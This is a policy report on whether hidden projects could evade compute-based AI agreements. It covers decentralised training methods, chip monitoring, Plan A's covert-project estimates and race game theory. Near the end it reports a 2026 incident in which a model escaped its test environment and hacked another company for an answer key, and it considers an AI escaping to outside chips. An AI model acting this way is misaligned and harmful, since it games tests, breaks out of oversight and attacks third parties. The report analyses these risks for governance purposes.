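I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ.

IBM reported in 2023 that such a chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, several times the figure for an H100, though at lower precision. The company spread a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights over five of these chips. Training is much harder because it requires billions of tiny, accurate changes to the weights, but the cells are imprecise. In 2018, IBM researchers trained networks with about 205,000 weights, using software for part of the work. They calculated,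 but did not measure, an efficiency about a hundred times that of the graphics processors of the time.

**Neuromorphic chips** imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up incoming pulses and sends its own when the total passes a threshold. Units that receive no pulses use very little energy, so the chips save the most energy when few units are active. In 2025, researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2 and measured about half the energy use of comparable models on a small Nvidia processor. Researchers have trained only tiny networks on such chips, such as a three-layer network on the first Loihi that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced much larger brain-inspired models in 2025, with up to 76 billion parameters, but trained them on ordinary graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX.

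Private laboratories may be further along than these publications suggest, but even a perfect device would have limited effects. If multiplication takes 80% of the energy in a training run and a new chip could do it without using any energy, the run would still need the other 20%, so a 650 MW site would need 130 MW. Ordinary chips would achieve the same saving in about three and a half years if their energy efficiency kept improving 1.6-fold a year.

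### Can scattered chips train one model?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in normal pretraining, chips analyse a batch of text, adjust the model slightly and share the adjustment with all the other chips, several times a second. Epoch AI calculates that over a home internet connection of 60 megabits a second, sharing one adjustment to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the full training run would take about 5,000 years.

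In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training, that lets each site work alone for longer. It repeats the following steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, whose weights are θ.
2. Site m trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others, and ends with weights θₘ.
3. Each site calculates its change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
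4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M, where M is the number of sites.
5. A second optimiser uses this average to update θ, and every site begins the next round from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is a decrease of 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimiser has momentum, so it lowers the weight further if earlier rounds also lowered it. In the original experiments, this optimiser produced much better models than plain averaging.

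With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the measured loss in quality was small. Later methods also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounded them heavily and saved the remainder for later rounds. This shrank each message by a factor of 146, from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Because the sites exchanged messages only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent full changes at every step.

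Scattering a training run still wastes compute, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a third. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, a run would need six times as much compute across 10,000 sites as at a single site, and about 2.5 times as much across 100. The hundred small sites in the last section, with 500,000 H100e between them, would then be equivalent to about 200,000 H100e in one place. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and the penalty seems to be smaller for larger models.

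DiLoCo also originally made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, removed this wait by having a central program combine the changes once enough sites have reported and let the others catch up. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, 16 independent groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop failed chips and continue. Google wanted to stop hardware faults from halting large training runs, but a scattered covert project would also benefit from this tolerance for faults.

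Covenant-72B is the largest well-documented model that developers have pretrained over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, though that is far more computing power than a home computer has. Automatic checks rejected participants' changes that didn't help the model. The finished model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense.

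0G Labs (2026) claims to have carried out an earlier and larger run with China Mobile in July 2025, training a model with 107 billion parameters. The number of parameters alone doesn't show how much compute a run used, because that also depends on how much text the model processed. The company began retraining the model in public in March 2026 so that others could check it.

By Rahman's figures, training GPT-5 took about 140 times as many operations as training Covenant-72B (an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ versus about 5 × 10²³). Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. The gap is probably wider for the leading models of late 2026, since frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year.

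Epoch AI concludes that the largest decentralised networks could expand 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. It bases that range on comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin. At its peak, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, had enough raw computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier training run.

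A government could spread training across its own sites without relying on volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that one owner coordinates across several sites from community projects that nobody controls. OpenAI and Google have openly done the first, training models across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10,000 MW run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects companies to enlarge single sites first. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because a site can produce useful attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

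Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit using sites too small for any proposed registration rule, though at a higher cost. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, so its results for frontier-sized runs are uncertain. Scattering the training also increases the number of chips a project needs. The project would need staff to install and repair machines in many places, and any of those workers could expose it.

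### Could a hardware surprise reverse the race?

If a rival invented a much better chip, it might overcome a shortage of ordinary ones. To cancel the 16-fold American advantage in compute that IFP estimates, a new chip would have to make the Chinese labs' total compute 16 times as large. If new hardware that is g times as powerful replaces a share p of the old hardware, total compute grows by a factor of

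1 − p + pg.

The table gives the g that would make this factor 16.

| Share of the rival's hardware replaced | Gain needed in the new hardware |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16-fold |
| 50% | 31-fold |
| 25% | 61-fold |
| 10% | 151-fold |

A smaller gain would still help. If the rival replaced a tenth of its hardware with chips 16 times as fast, its total compute would grow 2.5-fold, which is worth about four months by IFP's conversion. But the gain has to be in computing power. A chip that used a tenth of the electricity but was no faster would do little for Chinese developers, who are short of chips, not electricity, though it would help a covert project hide.

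New chips also take years to come into wide use. Google took 15 months to design, build and install its first AI chip, which was unusually fast. That chip used established manufacturing methods and only ran models that were already trained. Lightmatter, founded in 2017, took about eight years to publish its photonic processor. Ansari cites an estimate that even adding monitoring features to conventional chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

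The leader could usually adopt the invention too. American developers have more money to buy new chips, and many of the companies working on unconventional ones are American. Kryś and colleagues argue that large companies can likewise adopt any method of scattered training that works and apply it to far more chips.

The leader might not be able to adopt a rival's new chip in time if the rival kept it secret until it had produced the chip in large numbers, or if an agreement capped the leader's compute and the rival ignored the cap. Photonic and analogue chips don't need the most advanced factories, so a breakthrough could also let China do without the chipmaking machines that Western governments won't sell it. But nobody has yet trained anything close to a frontier model on such hardware. A breakthrough is very unlikely to put the rival ahead during a pause of a few months, and more plausibly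 could over five or ten years.

### How would monitoring rules have to change?

Existing proposals mostly define a large cluster by its computing speed. Rahman recommends adding a limit on memory, because chips with a lot of memory for their speed make scattered training easier. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power or more fast memory than 16 H100s. By his estimate, the extra limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality and would make a run of 10²⁵ operations roughly 50% more expensive. Most research workstations would stay below the memory limit. But that limit counts only one kind of fast memory, which some inference-only and wafer-scale designs don't use, so regulators would still need the computing limit to cover those.

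Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, which would let it serve users but not join a larger training run. Ansari cites warnings that such limits are becoming less useful as scattered training comes to need less communication.

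For the same reason, Rahman expects little from capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic. He prefers a register of chips whose locations can be verified, audits of suspicious purchases, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. American and Russian inspectors made 18 such inspections a year of each other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of illegal training runs.

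He rates the chip register and whistleblower rewards as highly effective against companies and other private groups. He rates no single measure above medium against a government. He rates whistleblower rewards low in that case because a foreign programme can't easily reach or protect people inside a state project.

Chips already in use are another weakness. Rahman warns that engineers can't add location checks or built-in licences to many of them. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor that monitors a chip from outside. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues also propose external devices, such as power sensors and taps on the cables between chips, but these help only at sites that inspectors can enter.

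Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as chips that count their own operations, are among the least developed. He cites an estimate that they would take about five and a half to eight years to become widespread. By then, China may depend much less on foreign factories. He argues that these tools don't have to be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree even on whether governments could rely on such hardware to check each other. Estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

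## How far could a hidden project get?

Any agreement to slow AI development has to allow for some chips escaping monitoring. The most detailed public attempt to work out what a project could do with those chips is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a proposed US-China agreement called Plan A. *AI 2040*, released on 9 July (Axios, *First look*, 2026), recommends the plan but doesn't predict it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures team put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%.

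### What would the United States and China agree to?

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement under which the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would continue developing AI, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raised at the same rate. They would publish their research methods and keep their models' weights secret. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at the level of the best human experts while people and AI systems worked on how to make more capable systems safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the agreement began.

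The scenario is optimistic about American decisions, but it is meant to show every other government behaving realistically, which includes cheating when that benefits it.

### How many chips could a government hide?

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers what would happen if the Chinese government started diverting chips a year before the agreement took effect. It estimates that the government could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the estimate leaves a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. It also assumes that both governments are competent. American intelligence agencies might still strongly suspect a violation, and the president would have to decide how to respond.

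In the branch of the scenario that follows a hidden project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. This is towards the low end of the range. The authors' median estimate was higher, at 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. Astral Codex Ten uses a round figure of 1.5% of the world's chips, which would be three million H100e.

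Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's compute, more than ten times the share in the scenario's branch. But the smugglers had several years, faced weak enforcement and sold to many separate buyers, while the diverters in Plan A have one year and face a government that is trying hard to stop them. If American enforcement stayed as weak as it was before 2026, the supplement's range would probably be too low.

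A cheating government might also use chips that inspectors can see. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* concedes in a footnote that a cheater could disguise forbidden research as permitted work in a monitored data centre, as one critic points out in the discussion of the plan. The critic also quotes the plan's target of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. The remaining 0.1% of 200 million H100e would be 200,000, which matches the low end of the estimate for hidden chips.

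### How far behind would the project be?

The scenario assumes that roughly half of the world's AI compute goes to AI research. The project's competitors would then have about 100 million H100e for research, 200 times as much as the project. By IFP's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling, the project would be

3.25 × log₂(200) ≈ 25 months

behind. The table applies the same rule to the other estimates of how much a government could hide.

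| Share of world compute hidden | Hidden chips (H100e) | Competitors' advantage in research compute | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 500-fold | 29 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 200-fold | 25 |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 67-fold | 20 |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 36-fold | 17 |

Hiding 14 times as many chips brings the project only 12 months closer, so a moderate error in the chip count changes the answer fairly little. The rule is less certain, because IFP worked it out for a 16-fold gap and nobody has tested it at 200-fold.

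The calculation also treats all the licensed developers as a single developer. If five equal companies divided the research compute and kept their methods secret, each would have 40 times as much compute as the hidden project, and the lead would shrink to about 17 months. Under Plan A, the companies would share their methods and so learn from each other's experiments, but no single company could train a model on all the chips.

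### Why would a freeze help the hidden project?

Suppose the hidden project starts 25 months behind the leader and advances at the normal pace. If the leader also advances at that pace, the gap stays at 25 months. If an agreement freezes the leader's progress, the project catches up after 25 months and then moves ahead. An 18-month pause would end before the project caught up, while a five-year pause would leave it almost three years ahead.

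But a project with a fixed stock of chips could hardly keep up the normal pace. At 3.25 months per doubling, a year of normal progress is equivalent to about 13 times as much compute. Developers have achieved this by both adding chips and improving their methods. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined growth of about 15-fold a year. A project that couldn't get new chips could progress only by improving its methods. It would also lose chips over time. One critic of the plan thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use.

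If methods improve a-fold each year, the time needed to make up a gap of G-fold in compute is

ln(G) / ln(a) years.

Estimates of the yearly gain, a, vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold gain, as Scher and Thiergart did, but also listed a tenfold estimate. These rates describe an open industry with many developers and a growing supply of chips. For a hidden project in a world that had shut down AI development, the AI Futures Project imagined "an OOM or two" (a factor of ten to a hundred) over about ten years, or only 1.26-fold to 1.58-fold a year.

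| Yearly gain from better methods | Years to make up a 200-fold gap | Years to make one normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 23 | 11 |
| 1.58-fold | 12 | 6 |
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The last column matters if the government gives its hidden project a copy of the country's best model when the agreement starts. If that model is at the frontier, the project has no gap to close, and its first real improvement puts it ahead of a frozen leader. A small improvement wouldn't be decisive, so the danger depends on how long the project needs to get well ahead of that leader.

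Astral Codex Ten gives the plan's estimate as "somewhere north of a decade" before a hidden AI could begin a runaway acceleration. One reader was baffled that it would take so long. In the scenario's racing branch, developers reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun, but by the reader's calculation the hidden project would need until about 2044. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has far less of it.

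How far a hidden project could get depends on how much research speed rises with compute. If speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with a two-hundredth of the compute needs about 14 years to do one year's work. If speed rises only with the cube root, it needs about six. This calculation is simpler than the paper's own model, but it shows how sensitive the estimate of a decade is to a relationship that nobody has measured at this scale.

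Under Plan A, the leaders keep adding chips until the mid-2030s, so the hidden project falls further behind. If the licensed stock grew 2.5-fold a year for three years while the hidden stock stayed the same, a 200-fold disadvantage would become about 3,000-fold, or 38 months. The hidden project's best opportunity would come in the long pause that follows. The AI Futures Project expects better monitoring and reliable lie detectors to have ruled out a hidden project by 2040, but one of its members thinks such lie detectors are only about two-thirds likely during such a pause. The group also thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of this size without lie detectors.

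### What if the project learns from everyone else?

A hidden project doesn't have to invent its own methods if it can read about other people's. Under Plan A's "total research transparency", a covert project, like anyone else, could see nearly everything that an AI company's researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at METR, welcomes this because outsiders could check whether a company was following the rules, but concedes that the United States would be giving up a huge part of its lead over China.

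The plan concedes that a new approach to AI would go straight to any covert projects, and that nobody could undo this. In the table above, open publication might move the hidden project from the 1.26-fold row towards the threefold row, and cut 23 years to about five.

One proposal is for most AI progress to come from chips, because hidden projects can copy methods but not chips. Regulators would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks and techniques that work only on very large systems. Companies would also have less reason to look for new methods if they had to give them away.

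Several readers doubted that last point, because a company can profit from being first even if others soon copy its work, and researchers have long published for recognition. One of the plan's authors conceded on a podcast that slowing research would have to depend mainly on regulation rather than transparency.

Regulation may not be able to contain hidden advances. Another critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the model has become more intelligent, but American regulators are busy with complaints about biased models and an undersea data centre that harms fish. By the time they start talks with Indian regulators, European and American companies have copied the method. The critic doubts that governments could slow progress in methods by more than half.

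Slowing progress by half would still help a great deal. A threefold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold, and the hidden project would need almost ten years instead of five to close a 200-fold gap. That is close to the paper's estimate, but it assumes regulators achieve the most this critic thinks possible.

### What if a better method needs very few chips?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI could work more like the brain, thinks that large data centres may be the wrong thing to watch. In his view, general AI needs a new approach, and researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results are the most likely to find it. Once it is developed, he expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

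The human brain is the main reason to take seriously the idea that a hidden project could get far, since it learns a great deal from little data on about 20 watts. Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary widely, but one rough figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what a single H100 can do. By that estimate, a project with 500,000 H100 equivalents could run the equivalent of half a million brains. One reader of Plan A pointed out that the project could also run a simulated brain at a hundred times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months.

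These calculations show what the hardware might allow with the right algorithm, which nobody has. An estimate of how much computing a brain performs does little to explain how to reproduce what it computes. Another reader replied that around 90% of the progress in algorithms has depended on large amounts of compute. If so, a hidden project could not get most of the benefit by reading papers and running small experiments.

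Byrnes's argument is a serious objection to any agreement that works by counting chips, but it applies to more than covert state projects. If a few hundred chips were enough, a university or a small company would be as likely as a hidden project to make the breakthrough, and it could happen whether or not the leader had slowed down. A hidden project's half a million chips would matter mainly after the breakthrough, when it could run far more copies of the resulting AI than a smaller group could.

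One reader therefore proposed making it a crime to spread new AI methods. The AI Futures Project objected that such a law would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. The reader also wanted China and the United States to place officials in each other's laboratories. But both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could use it secretly, so the ban might stop amateurs but not the two governments best able to hide a large project.

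### How much does a late start matter?

Chips become more valuable to a hidden project once AI systems can do research. Without such systems, a government with 500,000 chips still needs people to think of the experiments it runs. If AI can do that work and one copy fits on one chip, the same government could have half a million AI researchers working inside its facility.

In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can do all the programming that AI research needs. One member of the team wrote that hidden projects are much more worrying if the agreement starts after that point. Under the square-root calculation, a hidden project needs 14 years to reach superintelligence if developers are a year away when the agreement begins, but only three and a half years if they are three months away. In the second case it would perhaps need less, because the model it takes with it is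 already skilled at AI research.

This leaves little time to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that his median date for fully automated AI research was the end of 2028. On that forecast, an agreement would have to begin by the end of 2027 to allow a full year before automation. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology needs one to two years of development before inspectors can use it. Many experts expect automation much later, which would leave more time, but a government that waits to find out may end up with the late start.

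The hidden rival could also be an AI system acting without its developer's consent. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, a model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key. It was not building a successor, but a more capable system with longer-term goals might try to. If that system escaped to chips elsewhere, it would be short of compute, like any other covert project. If it stayed in the leader's data centre and used the chips there, it would start with no disadvantage, and counting chips wouldn't reveal it. Plan A would therefore have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything a model does, and would limit the data centre's bandwidth so that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

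### What happens to the extra chips if the agreement fails?

Plan A keeps hidden projects behind by letting licensed projects add chips. Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress at the research group Forethought, objects that this builds up "dry tinder". While the agreement held, owners would use the new chips to serve customers and do permitted research. If it collapsed, they could quickly switch the chips to the research it had banned.

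Kokotajlo acknowledged this problem to 80,000 Hours, saying that a race restarted after a breakdown could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the agreement began. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock of compute would reach ten times its original size in two and a half years and a hundred times in five. The proposed remedy is to destroy the new chips if the agreement fails. Each side could control switches that destroy the other's chips, or companies could build new data centres where the rival can easily attack them. Under the second option, American companies would build in Mongolia and Chinese companies in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

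The alternative is to limit chips and let methods improve. One reader thought such a limit could gain 15 to 30 years by itself, and the AI Futures Project regards it as one of about five plans that can compete with its own. Governments would also find it easier to enforce than restrictions on ideas, because factories and chips are physical objects.

However, limiting licensed chips would make hidden chips more important. If the licensed stock grew tenfold, the hidden project's disadvantage would rise from 200-fold to 2,000-fold, or from 25 months to about 36. If governments held the licensed stock constant, the disadvantage would stay at 200-fold, and better methods would keep helping the hidden project. Governments therefore have to choose between limiting the stock, which would slow the race if the agreement failed, and letting it grow, which would leave a hidden rival relatively weaker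 while the agreement lasted.

Some critics would go further and dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. They estimate that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so the race wouldn't resume immediately if an agreement failed. The AI Futures Project replied that even 100,000 hidden chips might give a government an important advantage in such a world. By 2040, that government's hidden project might be a few years from automating its own research while the rest of the world was still negotiating.

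The critics answered that a hidden project could do little with its advantage in a world without advanced robots. Even a very capable AI needs factories and machines to turn its plans into power, and other countries would notice the industrial build-up. Under Plan A, robots and enormous data centres would already exist, and a hidden AI that gained control of a small part of them could become dangerous much sooner. On this view, a hidden project is less likely to get ahead under Plan A, but would gain more if it did.

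### Would threatened sabotage deter a hidden project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. If one state came close, its rivals would sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Plan A's arrangement for destroying new data centres relies on a similar threat. Commenting on Plan A, Hendrycks said that a third of their discussion of deterrence was about verification, so they didn't mean the threat to work alone.

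Whether it deters depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a government expects to gain B if its hidden project succeeds and to lose D if a rival finds and attacks it. With a chance q of being found in time, cheating is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × B > q × D,

which means that q must be above B / (B + D) to deter it. If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of discovery is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90%.

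One critic of Plan A estimates that, in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a covert project. Those odds would deter a government that valued success at less than about 2.3 times what it would lose from an attack if caught. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value success far more highly. But one that feared losing control of a superintelligence might see no gain, and the same critic expects that neither the United States nor China would try. Another reader was less hopeful, arguing that if both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain by secretly going a little above it.

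The threat of attack works best against large, visible projects, so it also gives governments a reason to hide them. An open project to build superintelligence could use all of a government's chips but would invite attack, while a hidden one might survive with perhaps a two-hundredth of the compute. Iraq's nuclear programme went into hiding in much the same way after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Hiding would slow a rival's AI project a great deal, which helps if the leader keeps developing AI, but a slow project that nobody finds could still overtake a leader that has paused.

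A government would also need to be willing to carry out the threat. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes Plan A as a stalemate in which each side can destroy the other's compute only if it accepts the destruction of its own, and criticizes the plan for giving almost no detail about how the parties would make decisions. Suppose American intelligence thought it 60% likely that China was hiding 0.25% of the world's chips. Destroying most of both countries' AI industries would be an extreme response to a suspicion, and if the Chinese government expected the United States to hesitate, it would have less to fear.

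One reader thought history supported the same conclusion. Some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but the United States never fought one. The reader expects states to interfere with each other instead in ways they can deny and that are too small to provoke retaliation. Such limited sabotage is easier than striking every new data centre, but the attacker has to know where the hidden project is.

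If the United States didn't know about the hidden chips, it could attack only those that China had declared, and China could do the same in return. Destroying the chips added since the agreement began would bring the hidden project's disadvantage back to about 200-fold, where it stood before the licensed stock grew. If the attacks spread to older data centres, the 500,000 hidden chips could become one of the largest stocks of AI compute left in the world.

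## What do models of races predict about precaution, and does secrecy make it worse?

The overtaking formula treated the leader's safety spending as fixed, but a leader that suspects a hidden rival may cut that spending and test its systems less carefully because it fears losing. Economists and political scientists study this choice with game theory, in which each side picks its best action given what it expects the other to do.

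### How does the basic model work?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple race that several later models build on. It has five rules:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds powerful AI first.
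4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the rival is D behind. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the rival can still win by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as

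s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply s ≤ D / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D / e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model.

With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If the leader tried to raise its safety level to 0.7 in the second case, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. That would give the rival an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.35 if it let the leader win.

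The table gives the risk of disaster for other leads.

| Leader's lead (D) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the race model, the risk is highest when the race is close. Taken literally, the model implies that developers who are roughly level take no precautions. But Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November 2026, and both tested and monitored their AI systems, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong for the race at that time.

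### Why can knowing more about a rival raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows them all. With two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
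|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher µ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners. Risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little idea whether cutting corners would change the result.

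Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Take e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one knows that it is near the top of the range and probably ahead. It chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e) = 0.95, and the risk is 5%. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one learns that its lead is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 when it knows only its own capability, and takes full precautions when it learns that its lead is 1.

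When enmity is high, close races raise the average risk more than lopsided ones lower it. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. If each team also knows the other's capability, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close. At high µ, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

More competitors usually raise the risk. At e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, and from 42% to 67% when they know every team's capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because extra teams then make a weak winner less likely.

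### Does the result survive if winning depends partly on luck?

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability. If two teams have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 each team has an even chance whatever its score, and as m grows the result approaches the original rule.

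In their main example, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only when m is above about 6. At m = 6, a team in an even race that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%, whereas in the original model the same sacrifice would guarantee a win. Luck plays a larger part when m is lower, so teams in a close race gain much less by cutting corners, and learning that the race is close is less dangerous. Teams that learn they are far apart still compete less, so sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer on average when m is below about 6.

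An AI race would be decisive if everyone knew how to make progress and needed only more chips, and less decisive if progress depended on unpredictable ideas. The leader has changed often since 2023, which suggests that the race hasn't been very decisive so far, but this could change. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on getting one.

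They also test their reasoning about information against four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 also started a race, though this time the Soviet lead was real and small, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and don't try to catch up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match them because none knew how far the programme had got.

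These cases illustrate how the model might work, but they are weak evidence for it. There are only four, and they mostly show how fast governments built weapons, not how much safety work they skipped.

### When does a rival take more risk than the leader?

The models so far treat the race as a single contest between fixed capabilities, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets a rival catch up by chance. Each side has one of three levels of knowledge and the same chance of moving up in every period. A side can use the technology at once or wait until it understands it better. Until it reaches the top level and can use the technology safely, the strongest version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster.

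If enmity is moderate, or if the rival is too weak to gain much by gambling, the rival waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the rival is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. A close race can then be safer than an uneven one, which is the opposite of the basic model's result.

The most dangerous rival in this account is some way behind but still able to win. A hidden project with a two-hundredth of the leader's compute might be too far behind to gain by rushing. That could change during a long pause, when the project gets close enough that taking risks could let it win, but still can't be sure of winning before the leader resumes.

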